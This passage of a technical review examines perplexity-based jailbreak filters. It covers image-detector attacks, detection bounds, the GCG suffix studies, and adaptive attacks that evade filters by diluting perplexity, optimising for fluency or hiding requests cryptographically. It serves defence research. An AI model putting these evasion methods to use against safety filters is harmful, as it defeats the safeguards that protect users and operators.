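Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found an even weaker result for a model that summarises news. They trained it on BBC articles, then tried to detect articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* by the perplexity of the summaries it wrote. The AUROC was 42.4%, worse than guessing, while a relative Mahalanobis score based on the same summaries reached 95.8%. This is only indirect evidence about jailbreak filters, because they measure the perplexity of the prompt, not the model's output.

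Perplexity is a reasonable rough measure of how unfamiliar a text is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses it to estimate how far statements lie from a model's training data. Its main findings also held for OLMo models, whose training text is public, when the researchers instead counted how often short word sequences occurred. But perplexity also depends on how confident the scoring model is. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares versions of a model saved at different points in training. On unfamiliar data, the most accurate version had some of the worst perplexity because it had become very confident. A scoring model that does well on ordinary text may therefore give misleading scores for unusual text.

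### Attacks on image detectors

An attacker with full access to an image detector can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the detector's score. The attacker then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that most helps the attack, and repeats. Researchers usually limit the total change to each pixel, measured in steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, so that the picture still looks the same to a person.

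Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, attacked ODIN and a confidence-calibrated classifier, both trained on CIFAR-10. They set the thresholds to pass 95% of normal images. ODIN detected more than 78% of unaltered outliers from every collection they tried. When they changed pixel values by up to 16 steps, ODIN missed between 97.4% and 99.8% of outliers from four collections of photographs and digits. With a limit of 8 steps, it missed between 68.8% and 81.6%.

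The confidence-calibrated classifier did better, missing at most 47.5% of the altered outliers. Even an attack with no limit on the changes didn't get every outlier past it. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the classifier gave their method too little information about which way to change the pixels. If so, a different attack might have worked better.

They also attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service, which they could only query. Using the confidence scores it returned, they made it label 30 harmless images as explicit, gory or otherwise objectionable. The attack took about 3,000 queries on average. An attacker could use such images to flood human moderators with false alarms, much as poisoned training data can make a spam filter block legitimate mail.

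Larger models were just as easy to fool. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested detectors built on large image models. These detectors matched or slightly exceeded human performance at telling images in CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 kinds of object, from images in CIFAR-10. Fort altered 128 of the outliers, which were the CIFAR-10 images, by at most one brightness step per pixel.

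| Score | AUROC before attack | AUROC after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| Match between image and class names (CLIP) | 94.7% | below 10% |

Averaging the scores of several detectors made them harder to fool, as did using the relative distance. But the best single score still lost 25 percentage points under a very small change of one brightness step.

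### How much robust training recovered

The main defence is *robust training*, or adversarial training, in which developers attack their own detector during training and teach it to classify the altered inputs correctly. This is like retraining a spam filter on mail with added good words, except that the developers generate new attacks throughout training.

Sehwag and colleagues added 5,000 altered outliers from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, to the training data of a classifier with an extra "none of these" label. The success rate of attacks that started from ImageNet photographs fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. When the training outliers came from a different collection, it fell only to 15.8%. Accuracy on normal images fell by no more than one percentage point when the outliers came from a single collection.

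Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, developed a more thorough version called ALOE. It trains on altered normal images as well as altered outliers, because an attacker may also want a detector to reject something normal, such as a stop sign. They allowed changes of one brightness step and altered both kinds of image in the tests. The table shows the share of outliers detected by ALOE and by the best detector they tested without robust training, both at a false-positive rate of 5%.

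| Normal images | Best earlier detector, no attack | Best earlier detector, attacked | ALOE, no attack | ALOE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | over 99.9% | 85.9% | over 99.9% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 1.0% | 95.5% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.4% | 0.5% | 41.5% | 11.5% |

ALOE solved the problem for traffic signs, recovered more than half of the lost detection for CIFAR-10, and recovered very little for CIFAR-100. It helped less when the normal images were more varied. That is discouraging for general-purpose chatbots, whose users send prompts on almost any subject in many languages and formats.

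Even these gains shrank when other researchers used stronger attacks. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) retested ALOE and several other defences with changes of up to eight brightness steps, which they argue still leave an image's meaning intact. Although they had trained the defences to withstand changes of that size, almost all did worse than guessing when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were altered. On CIFAR-10, ALOE had an AUROC of 28.7% with confidence as its score, compared with 91.3% in the original paper, although the two studies also used different outliers.

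OSAD, another of the defences, had looked robust because its developers tested its detector on images altered to fool the classifier instead of the detector. With this method, Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 81.3%. When they attacked the detector itself, the AUROC fell to 54.4%. Tests of jailbreak filters have the same flaw if they use suffixes optimised only against the language model.

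The researchers also built a defence called ATD, which learns from both real and artificial outliers. When they altered both the in-distribution images and the outliers, ATD had an AUROC of 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 55.3% on CIFAR-100. When they altered only the outliers, which is closer to jailbreaking because attackers normally control only their own prompts, it reached 86.2% and 73.9%. In the same test, the best earlier defence scored 64.8% on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 one called ATOM came close to ATD, with 72.8%. ATD's scores under attack were well below the 94.3% and 87.7% it reached without one. These results come from ATD's developers, and ALOE had also looked strong in its own developers' tests.

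Prompts differ from images in ways that help both defenders and attackers. An attacker can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount but can only replace one token with another, which makes the search for a successful prompt much slower. But a jailbreaker, like a spammer, can rewrite the whole text.

Sehwag and colleagues wanted the classifier to assign a false label with high confidence, and high confidence also got the image past the detector, so one optimisation achieved both goals. With an adversarial suffix, fooling the model and evading the detector can conflict, because the string that most reliably makes the model comply may be one that no person would write.

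### A limit on any detector

However a detector works, it can't separate attacks from innocent prompts better than the two groups actually differ. To state this precisely, let P be the distribution of innocent prompts and Q the distribution of attacks. A detector flags some set of prompts, A. Its false-positive rate is P(A), the probability that an innocent prompt falls in that set, and its detection rate is Q(A). The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is the largest gap between these probabilities for any possible set:

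TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The set that a detector flags is one of the possible sets, so the gap between its two rates can't exceed the maximum:

detection rate ≤ false-positive rate + TV(P, Q)

If an operator accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% and attackers have reduced the distance to 0.2, no detector can catch more than 20.1% of attacks, regardless of how much computing power it uses. Catching 90% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate requires a distance of at least 0.89. If the operator can accept a 10% rate because flagged prompts are only sent for a closer check, catching 90% still requires a distance of at least 0.80.

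The real detection rate can be much lower than this ceiling. Suppose a detector sorts prompts into three bands by perplexity:

| Perplexity | Innocent prompts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 50% |
| Medium | 35% | 25% |
| High | 5% | 25% |

The distance between these two distributions is 0.2, because attacks are 20 percentage points more common in the high band and less common in the others. Flagging the whole high band catches 25% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 5%, which is the most the bound allows at that rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, the detector could flag only one in fifty of the prompts in that band and would catch 0.5% of attacks, although the bound would allow 20.1%.

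The bound is especially restrictive for surface statistics. For a detector that uses only perplexity, it depends on the distance between the perplexity distributions of attacks and innocent prompts. That distance is never greater than the distance between the distributions of the prompts, and can be far smaller. If attackers match the perplexity distribution of innocent prompts exactly, the distance is zero, and the detector flags attacks no more often than innocent prompts, even if the attacks differ in other ways. A model that uses the full text of the same prompts might still recognise most of the attacks.

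The bound doesn't show how hard it is for attackers to reduce the distance. They have to keep the attack working while making it look ordinary, which may take a lot of computation or make the model refuse more often.

Nobody can calculate the distance for real prompts either, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible prompt. Test results give only a minimum. If a filter catches 90% of a set of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate, the distance for those attacks is at least 0.89, but that minimum may not hold for the different attacks the next attacker chooses.

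The limit also applies only to prompts judged one at a time. If a detector judged ten independent prompts from the same user together, a distance of 0.2 per prompt could grow to as much as 0.89 (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An operator that tracks accounts could therefore catch persistent attackers whose individual prompts are hard to tell from ordinary ones.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

The total variation bound does not account for the detector's computing power. Attacks and innocent prompts may differ in ways that a detector could find only with more time than it has. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that this can make attacks undetectable to any filter that runs much faster than the model it protects.

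Their filter may query the model during training but can't see its internal workings, and it has to let innocent prompts through with high probability. They consider the difference in speed realistic. If a filter were as powerful as the model, its owner could use it in place of the model, and would also have to make sure the filter itself was safe.

The theorem states that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a way of generating attacks on it such that the attacks produce harmful answers but no sufficiently fast filter can tell them from the innocent prompts. It assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the standard example, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Cryptographers believe that there is no shortcut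 without the primes, even with many processors, but the puzzle's creator knows them and can compute the answer quickly.

In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in the random choices behind an ordinary text. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next tokens. The attacker replaces those numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted request, which look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. The resulting text reads like any other from the same source. The target model recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that runs too briefly to solve the puzzle can't detect the request. Perplexity, length and characters per token are quick to compute, so they would look normal.

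The result is a limited guide to practice mainly because its target model is contrived, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. They designed it to search every prompt for a hidden puzzle. The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that today's chatbots can be attacked this way. They reply that flaws that once seemed artificial have led to real losses in cryptography, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which the thief stole more than $60 million. They also prove that attacks can defeat much more powerful filters, but these proofs assume a model that cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

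Enciphered jailbreaks already exploit a milder form of the same gap, in which the main model can read a cipher that its guard model can't. But an ordinary cipher makes the prompt look strange in ways a surface statistic can measure. The prompts in the proof have no such trace, and to catch them a filter would need about as much computing time as the model, or access to the model's internal workings.

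## A perplexity and length classifier for machine-made suffixes

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that generates adversarial suffixes automatically. They released the code and showed that suffixes found on freely downloadable models could also work on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots. The suffixes look very strange, so perplexity filters were an obvious defence to try.

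### Why GCG produces gibberish

A chatbot that starts an answer by agreeing to help often goes on to help. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, explains that GCG therefore searches for a suffix that makes the model open with an affirmative phrase. The search starts from a meaningless placeholder and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's internal calculations to find swaps that make such an opening more likely.

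GCG does not optimize its suffixes for readability. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) point out in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* that later attacks added readability as a second goal. Without that goal, a search has almost no chance of ending on readable text, because so few possible strings are readable. If 50 out of 50,000 tokens would read naturally at each position, only one ten-token string in 10³⁰ would read naturally throughout.

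The resulting suffixes are not much more predictable than random tokens. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a LessWrong post, fits a simple model to GCG prompts and estimates that the suffix alone has a perplexity of about 25,000 under GPT-2. A model that assigned every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 50,257, the size of GPT-2's vocabulary (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*).

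### 1,486 attacks and 175,000 innocent prompts

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) ran the published GCG code against Vicuna, a small open chatbot, using 67 harmful requests. This produced 1,407 prompts in 50 hours on one graphics processor. They added 79 jailbreaks written by hand for GPT-4.

The comparison set contained 174,923 innocent prompts from seven public sources. Two-thirds came from Tapir, a collection for training models to follow instructions. Most of the others were reading-comprehension passages, reasoning problems and requests about Python code. Only 6,994, or 4%, were messages from real conversations with GPT-4.

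Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of every prompt. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000. Some of the rest still ended in the placeholder, a row of exclamation marks, and scored below 18 because repetition is easy to predict. Alon and Kamfonas found no sign that these prompts worked and didn't count them as attacks. All the other GCG prompts scored above 200.

A threshold between 200 and 1,000 would therefore catch nearly all of the suffixes. But some innocent prompts also scored above 1,000, and a few scored ten times higher than the attacks.

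### Innocent prompts that score high

Many of the innocent prompts with very high perplexity were single words or short phrases from conversations. A language model has little context for predicting the first few tokens of a text, so it gives them low probabilities. These tokens hardly affect the average over a long text but can dominate it in a short one.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, using GPT-2 Large on 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Most passages under 25 tokens had a perplexity between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. In one example, a 17-token sentence about the emperor Nero scored 77.3 and the 10-token sentence after it scored 187.9. The two sentences scored 60.6 as one text.

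When Wang and colleagues removed only the last punctuation mark from each passage, the average perplexity rose from 169 to 280, and the change was largest for short passages. People often leave out the final full stop in chat messages, which probably raises the perplexity of those messages even further.

GPT-2 returned no valid perplexity for one-word messages such as "continue", "thanks" and "yes", presumably because a single token has no earlier token to predict it from. Alon and Kamfonas note that these messages make sense as replies in a conversation. A filter that scored each message together with the preceding conversation would avoid part of the problem.

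Unusual content raised the scores of short messages further. Alon and Kamfonas list mathematical expressions, program code, misspellings, irregular symbols and words from other languages as examples.

The scores for other languages largely reflect GPT-2's training data. Radford and colleagues collected about eight million web pages linked from upvoted posts on the forum Reddit. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, which documents a public reconstruction of that collection, OpenAI also removed pages that weren't in English. An ordinary sentence in Turkish or Thai is therefore unlike almost everything GPT-2 learned from. A scoring model trained on many languages should do better on such sentences, but Alon and Kamfonas used only GPT-2.

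### Length as a second feature

A GCG prompt contains a complete request followed by a long suffix, so it can't be very short. Many of the innocent prompts with huge perplexities were only a few tokens long. Alon and Kamfonas therefore gave their classifier both the perplexity of each prompt and its length in tokens.

Suppose a four-token message has a perplexity of 3,000 and a 45-token attack has a perplexity of 1,700. Any perplexity threshold that catches the attack also flags the message. A rule that flags only prompts with a perplexity above 400 and more than 25 tokens catches the attack and lets the message through.

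They trained a classifier instead of writing such a rule by hand. They used LightGBM, a program that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree applies yes-or-no tests, such as whether the perplexity exceeds some value or the prompt is longer than some number of tokens. Together, the trees can mark off an irregular region of the perplexity–length plane as suspicious.

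The LessWrong post reproduced much of the underlying data. Its perplexities for the 79 hand-written jailbreaks differed from the originals by about 0.2%. It also explains why the perplexity of the GCG prompts falls steadily as their length increases. The suffixes were all about equally long, so the longer prompts had longer requests, and the extra ordinary text brought the average down.

The post suggests looking at individual tokens instead. It takes how improbable each token was and subtracts the entropy, which is the model's uncertainty just before that token. The two tend to rise and fall together in ordinary text, but the tokens in a GCG suffix are improbable even where the model's uncertainty is fairly low. Subtracting the entropy might also reduce false alarms on short messages, since uncertainty is usually high at the start of a text. The post shows that the resulting score separates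 requests from suffixes, but doesn't measure how often a filter based on it would flag innocent prompts.

### What the F2 scores imply

Alon and Kamfonas trained the classifier on half of the attacks and 70% of the innocent prompts. They set aside a quarter of the attacks and 15% of the innocent prompts (about 26,200) for the final test, and used the rest to choose a threshold.

In the test, the classifier caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks (98.9%). It missed all 23 hand-written jailbreaks.

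They summarise performance with the *F2 score*, which combines detection rate and precision but gives more weight to detection. In terms of counts, it is:

F2 = 5 × attacks caught / (5 × attacks caught + 4 × attacks missed + innocent prompts flagged)

The F2 score counts a missed attack as much as four false alarms. The best single perplexity threshold, about 1,000, had an F2 score of 87.2%, compared with 94.2% for the two-feature classifier. Without the hand-written jailbreaks, the scores were 91.6% and 99.1%.

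The classifier flagged one innocent prompt, a number that can be worked out from its F2 scores and its counts of caught and missed attacks. With 355 attacks caught, 27 missed and one false positive, the F2 score is 1,775 / (1,775 + 108 + 1), or 94.2%. Without the 23 hand-written jailbreaks, all of which it missed, the score is 1,775 / (1,775 + 16 + 1), or 99.1%. No other number of false positives matches both scores.

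The same method gives approximate figures for the single thresholds. None of the 23 hand-written jailbreaks had a perplexity close to 400, so both thresholds must have missed them all. Removing these jailbreaks changes only the number of misses, so the F2 scores with and without them limit how many suffixes each threshold could have caught and how many innocent prompts it could have flagged. The table gives ranges because the published scores are rounded.

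| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, suffixes only | Suffix attacks caught (of 359) | Innocent prompts flagged (of about 26,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | 352–359 (implied) | 230–270 (implied) |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | 327–339 (implied) | 20–75 (implied) |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% | 355 | 1 (implied) |

The calculation also helps settle a contradiction between the paper's text, which attributes every miss to the hand-written jailbreaks, and its results table, which lists four missed GCG prompts. The F2 scores support the table, because no number of false positives would produce both 94.2% and 99.1% if the classifier had caught all 359 suffix attacks. The table's count of zero false positives can't be used to check the single false alarm, because the table covers only the two attack collections.

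Adding length clearly helped, because a filter using perplexity alone had to flag more than 200 times as many innocent prompts to catch about as many suffixes as the classifier did. This difference matters most when attacks are rare. If one prompt in a thousand were a suffix attack, about 9% of the prompts flagged at a perplexity threshold of 400 would be attacks, compared with roughly a third at 1,000 and 96% for the classifier. The 96% figure is very uncertain because it depends on one false alarm.

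However, the implied false-positive rate for plain perplexity was about 1% at a threshold of 400 and no more than 0.3% at 1,000, which is better than its reputation. Alon and Kamfonas call false positives "a significant challenge" for it, and *Against The Achilles' Heel* repeats that perplexity filtering alone can have a high false-positive rate.

Those low rates are due in large part to the choice of innocent prompts. Most were complete instructions or long passages, and few were short chat messages, which tend to have high perplexity. If at least half of the false positives at a perplexity threshold of 400 came from the GPT-4 conversations, the filter flagged more than a tenth of the messages in them. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that data reflecting real use would have been better.

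### Attacks outside the learned region

The classifier failed on hand-written jailbreaks even though about half of the 79 were available for training. Most had a perplexity between 20 and 60 and were about 50 to 1,200 tokens long. Many innocent prompts have similar values, so no classifier limited to those two features could separate the two groups well. Later studies of fluent jailbreaks ran into the same problem.

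The overall F2 score of 94.2% reflects little of this failure because the test contained so few hand-written jailbreaks. With equal numbers of hand-written and suffix attacks, and unchanged performance on each type, the score would have been about 55%.

The result for suffixes is much stronger, but the test was easy because nobody tried to evade the classifier. Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG with its default settings, which don't penalize high perplexity. They also counted prompts as attacks by intent, whether or not the prompts obtained a forbidden answer. They show several that worked on Vicuna but don't report a success rate, so the 98.9% isn't a detection rate for working attacks.

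The test attacks also resembled the training attacks unusually closely, because all of them came from the same 67 requests, with about 20 suffixes for each. The researchers don't mention keeping all the prompts for a request together when they divided the data. If they didn't, nearly every request in the test also appeared in training. The classifier couldn't memorise the wording, but it could learn the narrow range of lengths that these requests and suffixes produce.

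The classifier is fragile because it flags a prompt only if the prompt is both strange and reasonably long. An attacker who shortens the suffix makes the prompt more like the short, odd messages that the classifier learned to let through. Jain and colleagues found that shorter suffixes also evaded ordinary perplexity filters more often.

A longer request could help the attacker too. In the LessWrong post's model, the request has a perplexity of 10, and the suffix has about 28 tokens and a perplexity of 25,000. With a request of 14 or 15 tokens, typical of the GCG prompts in the experiment, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 1,700. With a request of 100 tokens, this falls to about 55, which is within the usual range for hand-written jailbreaks. In a more varied set of GCG prompts, also covered in the post, those approaching 1,000 tokens were increasingly hard to tell apart from the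 same requests without a suffix. Windowed perplexity would counter this dilution, but Alon and Kamfonas's classifier uses a single average for the whole prompt.

The classifier accepts high-perplexity prompts only if they are short, so it could flag a long, innocent message as a suffix attack if the message is in a language that GPT-2 models poorly. The seven collections of innocent prompts were mainly in English, so the single false positive among them is weak evidence of how often the classifier would flag innocent prompts in other languages.

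## Perplexity filters against attackers who optimise for low perplexity

Alon and Kamfonas tested their classifier only on attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Two other studies tested perplexity filters against attackers who searched for jailbreak prompts with low perplexity. Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that the attack lost most of its effectiveness when it also had to keep perplexity low. In contrast, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues found in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2025) that the strongest attack they tested lost very little.

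### Adding perplexity to the attacker's objective

Jain and colleagues used GCG to build 20-token suffixes on two open chatbots, Vicuna and Guanaco. Without a filter, the suffixes worked 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% of the time on Guanaco. None got past a perplexity filter, whether it scored the whole prompt or ten-token chunks. Jain and colleagues set both filters' thresholds using the plainly worded requests in AdvBench. The threshold for chunks was the highest perplexity of any ten-token chunk in those requests.

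The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. GCG's search minimises a *loss*, a number that falls as an affirmative opening becomes more likely. The adapted attack minimised a weighted sum instead:

L = (1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl

L_target is the original loss, and L_ppl falls as the prompt becomes more predictable. The weight α sets how much predictability counts. The attack is ordinary GCG when α = 0, and it optimises only for fluent text when α = 1.

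Suppose the search must choose between two suffixes. Suffix A is more effective but less readable, with a target loss of 1 and a perplexity loss of 9. Suffix B has a target loss of 1.8 and a perplexity loss of 5. At α = 0.1, the weighted totals are 1.8 for A and 2.12 for B, so the search keeps A. At α = 0.2, they are 2.6 and 2.44, so it keeps B and accepts a less effective attack.

Jain and colleagues tried several weights on 100 AdvBench requests. At α = 0.1, nearly all of the attacks passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, the model also complied about as often with the suffix as without it. At higher weights, the suffix made the model less likely to comply.

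Shortening the suffix helped the attacker. The table shows the results at α = 0.1.

| Suffix length | Attack success, without the filter | Passed the ten-token windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

Jain and colleagues note that a longer suffix doesn't necessarily help the attacker. It allows more possible strings, but the search can test only a limited number of them.

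The ten-token result weakens the study's conclusion that the adapted attack was ineffective. Bare requests succeeded 5% of the time on Vicuna and 31% of the time on Guanaco, so a suffix with a 52% success rate still helped the attacker. The study doesn't report what share of suffixes both jailbroke the model and passed the windowed filter, which is the figure that matters to an attacker. For ten-token suffixes, that share can't exceed 32%, and it would be about 17% if the two outcomes were independent.

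The success rates are rough. Jain and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "illegal". This rule counts a rambling, useless answer as a success and a harmful answer that contains the word "illegal" as a failure.

The windowed filter's false-positive rate averages 8.9% but varies widely between scoring models, from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco. This variation is unsurprising, because the researchers set the threshold using only harmful requests, which does not limit how many innocent prompts score above it. They thought the filter could still help decide which prompts need further checks.

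### Why searching over text seemed too hard

Jain and colleagues thought the combined objective failed because attackers can't adjust text in tiny steps, the way they can adjust an image. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 adjustable values, while a 20-token suffix has 20 positions. GCG needs thousands of model evaluations to find a suffix that works, which can take hours on several graphics processors. Requiring the suffix to be predictable too rules out most of the strings that would otherwise work.

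With images, the researchers would have expected an attacker to satisfy both goals easily. They therefore suggested that simple filters might protect language models much better than they had protected image classifiers. They limited this suggestion to the search methods of 2023, and wrote that the weakness of those methods "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." They said the most important open question was whether someone could develop much better methods.

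### Lowering the average without a search

An attacker may not need a better search to beat a filter that scores the whole prompt. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) showed this in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, using a deliberately simple task. They trained three chatbots never to write the word "purple" and counted any answer containing it as a failure, so the forbidden output was unambiguous. They then added a perplexity filter modelled on Alon and Kamfonas's.

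The filter stopped every standard GCG suffix. When Kim and colleagues diluted the suffix with predictable text, the defence succeeded on only 0%, 6.7% and 24.2% of prompts, depending on the chatbot. The added text lowered the average perplexity without making the suffix itself any less unusual.

Their conclusion that no classifier based on perplexity or length could stop this attack is too strong. A windowed filter would still have scored the suffix almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Nearly all the diluted prompts also had a lower perplexity than any natural prompt in the test, so a filter that flagged unusually low values would have caught them. An attacker who knew about such a filter could presumably have aimed for an ordinary value.

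*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes a similar weakness in filters for documents that an AI system retrieves. The study's malicious documents initially had higher perplexity under GPT-2 than clean ones. The researchers then exploited the low perplexity of repetitive text to bring the scores into the range of clean documents without changing the malicious text's meaning. The paper concludes that perplexity is inadequate as a main defence against its attack.

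Because diluting the average is so easy, the serious question is whether attackers can get past a windowed filter.

### A filter built from pairs of tokens

Boreiko and colleagues wanted a common standard for comparing jailbreak attacks, which vary greatly in how readable their prompts are and how much computation they need. Under their standard, a jailbreak counts only if it passes a perplexity filter. Different language models give the same text different perplexities, so they built a much simpler model that doesn't depend on the chatbot under attack. It counts how often each token follows each other token in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and computer code:

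P(token | previous token) = occurrences of the pair / occurrences of the previous token

They added one to every pair's count, so that a pair missing from the collection gets a very low probability instead of zero. The filter slides an eight-token window along the prompt. Eight tokens contain seven adjacent pairs, and the window's perplexity is:

PPL = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7)

The filter rejects the prompt if any window's perplexity reaches 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of windows from natural text would pass, and 99.9% of 27,630 ordinary instructions also passed. They call this a "true positive rate" of 99.9% because they treat natural text as the positive class. In the usual terms for a jailbreak detector, it is a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

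This threshold tolerates a lot of strange text. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 300 and a pair that never occurs in the collection has a probability of 1 in 10 million. A window with four ordinary pairs and three unseen ones has a perplexity of about 26,000 and passes. With three ordinary pairs and four unseen ones, the perplexity is about 115,000, and the filter rejects the prompt.

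Boreiko and colleagues found that counting longer sequences made the filter worse. Many natural sequences of three or more tokens are rare or missing even in a very large collection of text, so they look almost as suspicious as gibberish.

### The filter as a limit on the search

Boreiko and colleagues adapted five published attacks (GCG, PRS, AutoDAN, BEAST and PAIR) to discard any candidate prompt that the filter would reject. PRS, the strongest, puts the request in a hand-written template and improves a suffix through random changes. AutoDAN evolves readable templates, BEAST builds a suffix from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request.

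They ran the attacks on ten open chatbots with 300 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. A language model trained for the purpose judged the answers, and it agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample of 2,000. This is a stricter test than checking that an answer contains no refusal phrases. The table shows averages over the ten chatbots.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
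|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The paper prints an average of 9% for GCG without adaptation, but its figures for the ten individual chatbots average about 1%.

An evaluation using only published attacks would have shown the filter reducing the strongest attack's success rate from 89% to zero. The filter stopped only about 8% of the adapted PRS attacks that would otherwise have worked. The adapted PRS and GCG attacks also did better than the three attacks designed to produce more readable prompts.

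The filter helped most on Llama 2 7B, an older chatbot from Meta, where it cut the success rate of PRS from 82% to 63%. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell only from 97% to 96%. This may be because the original attack on Llama 2 relied heavily on pairs that never occur in the collection, while the original attack on Llama 3.1 already used more common pairs and so needed fewer changes.

The adapted suffixes were still gibberish to a human reader. On Llama 2 7B, adapting the attack cut the median perplexity under the pair-counting model from about 12 million to 36,045, just below the threshold. The perplexity of the worst stretches, measured by Llama 2 itself, fell from about 784,000 to 56,000. A filter that used a full language model might have caught these particular suffixes.

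Boreiko and colleagues therefore also adapted the PRS attack to filters that use Llama 2 7B's own perplexity. They set each filter to pass 99.9% of ordinary instructions and tested the attack against each one on 50 HarmBench requests.

| Filter | Attack success | Median computation (operations) | Compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
| Pair-counting model, windowed | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 times |
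| Llama 2 perplexity, windowed | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 times |
| Llama 2 perplexity, whole prompt | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 6.8 times |

For the last row, the researchers reused the prompts they had built against the windowed Llama 2 filter, and all of them also passed the whole-prompt filter. An attacker facing only the whole-prompt filter could probably beat it with less computation.

The identical success rates don't show that the filters are equally strong, either. To save computation, the researchers gave the attack on the Llama 2 filter only a tenth as many search steps and let it stop earlier. With the same step limit and stopping rule as the attack on the pair-counting filter, it might have succeeded more often, using more computation.

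### How much the two studies really disagree

Better attacks explain only part of the difference in verdicts. PRS is much stronger than GCG, but GCG also kept most of its success in Boreiko and colleagues' test, falling from 28% to 24%. The way they adapted it probably helped. If suffixes A and B in the earlier example both pass the filter, a search that uses the filter only as a limit will keep A because it is more effective, while one that minimises the weighted sum may choose B, giving up effectiveness for fluency that the filter doesn't require.

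The thresholds differed even more than the attacks. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged about 9% of innocent prompts, while Boreiko and colleagues allowed theirs to flag only 0.1%. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their threshold to flag 5% of natural text, PRS could hardly exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B, which is much closer to the 2023 result. Both studies are consistent with the view that a windowed filter can stop many adapted attacks, but only if it is allowed to flag a substantial share of ordinary text.

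Even the stricter threshold does not make the filter a reliable detector. PRS succeeded about 90% of the time without a filter and 25% of the time at this threshold, so the filter stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This estimate is based on only 50 requests and on the chatbot where the filter had helped most.

The false positive rate is probably also higher than 5%. Boreiko and colleagues calibrated their thresholds on eight-token windows, and the filter flags a prompt if any window exceeds the threshold. If a benign prompt had three independent windows, each with a 5% chance of exceeding it, the prompt would have about a 14% chance of being flagged, which is far too high for a filter that blocks prompts outright.

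### Languages other than English

The 0.1% false-positive rate applies to English. Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 HarmBench requests into twelve other languages to test the filter on those too. These requests use ordinary wording, so the filter should let them through.

| Language | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% |
| Polish | 52.3% |
| Czech | 51.7% |
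| French | 37.7% |
| German | 29.0% |
| Spanish | 26.3% |
| Turkish | 17.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Japanese | 0.3% |
| English (original) | 0.3% |
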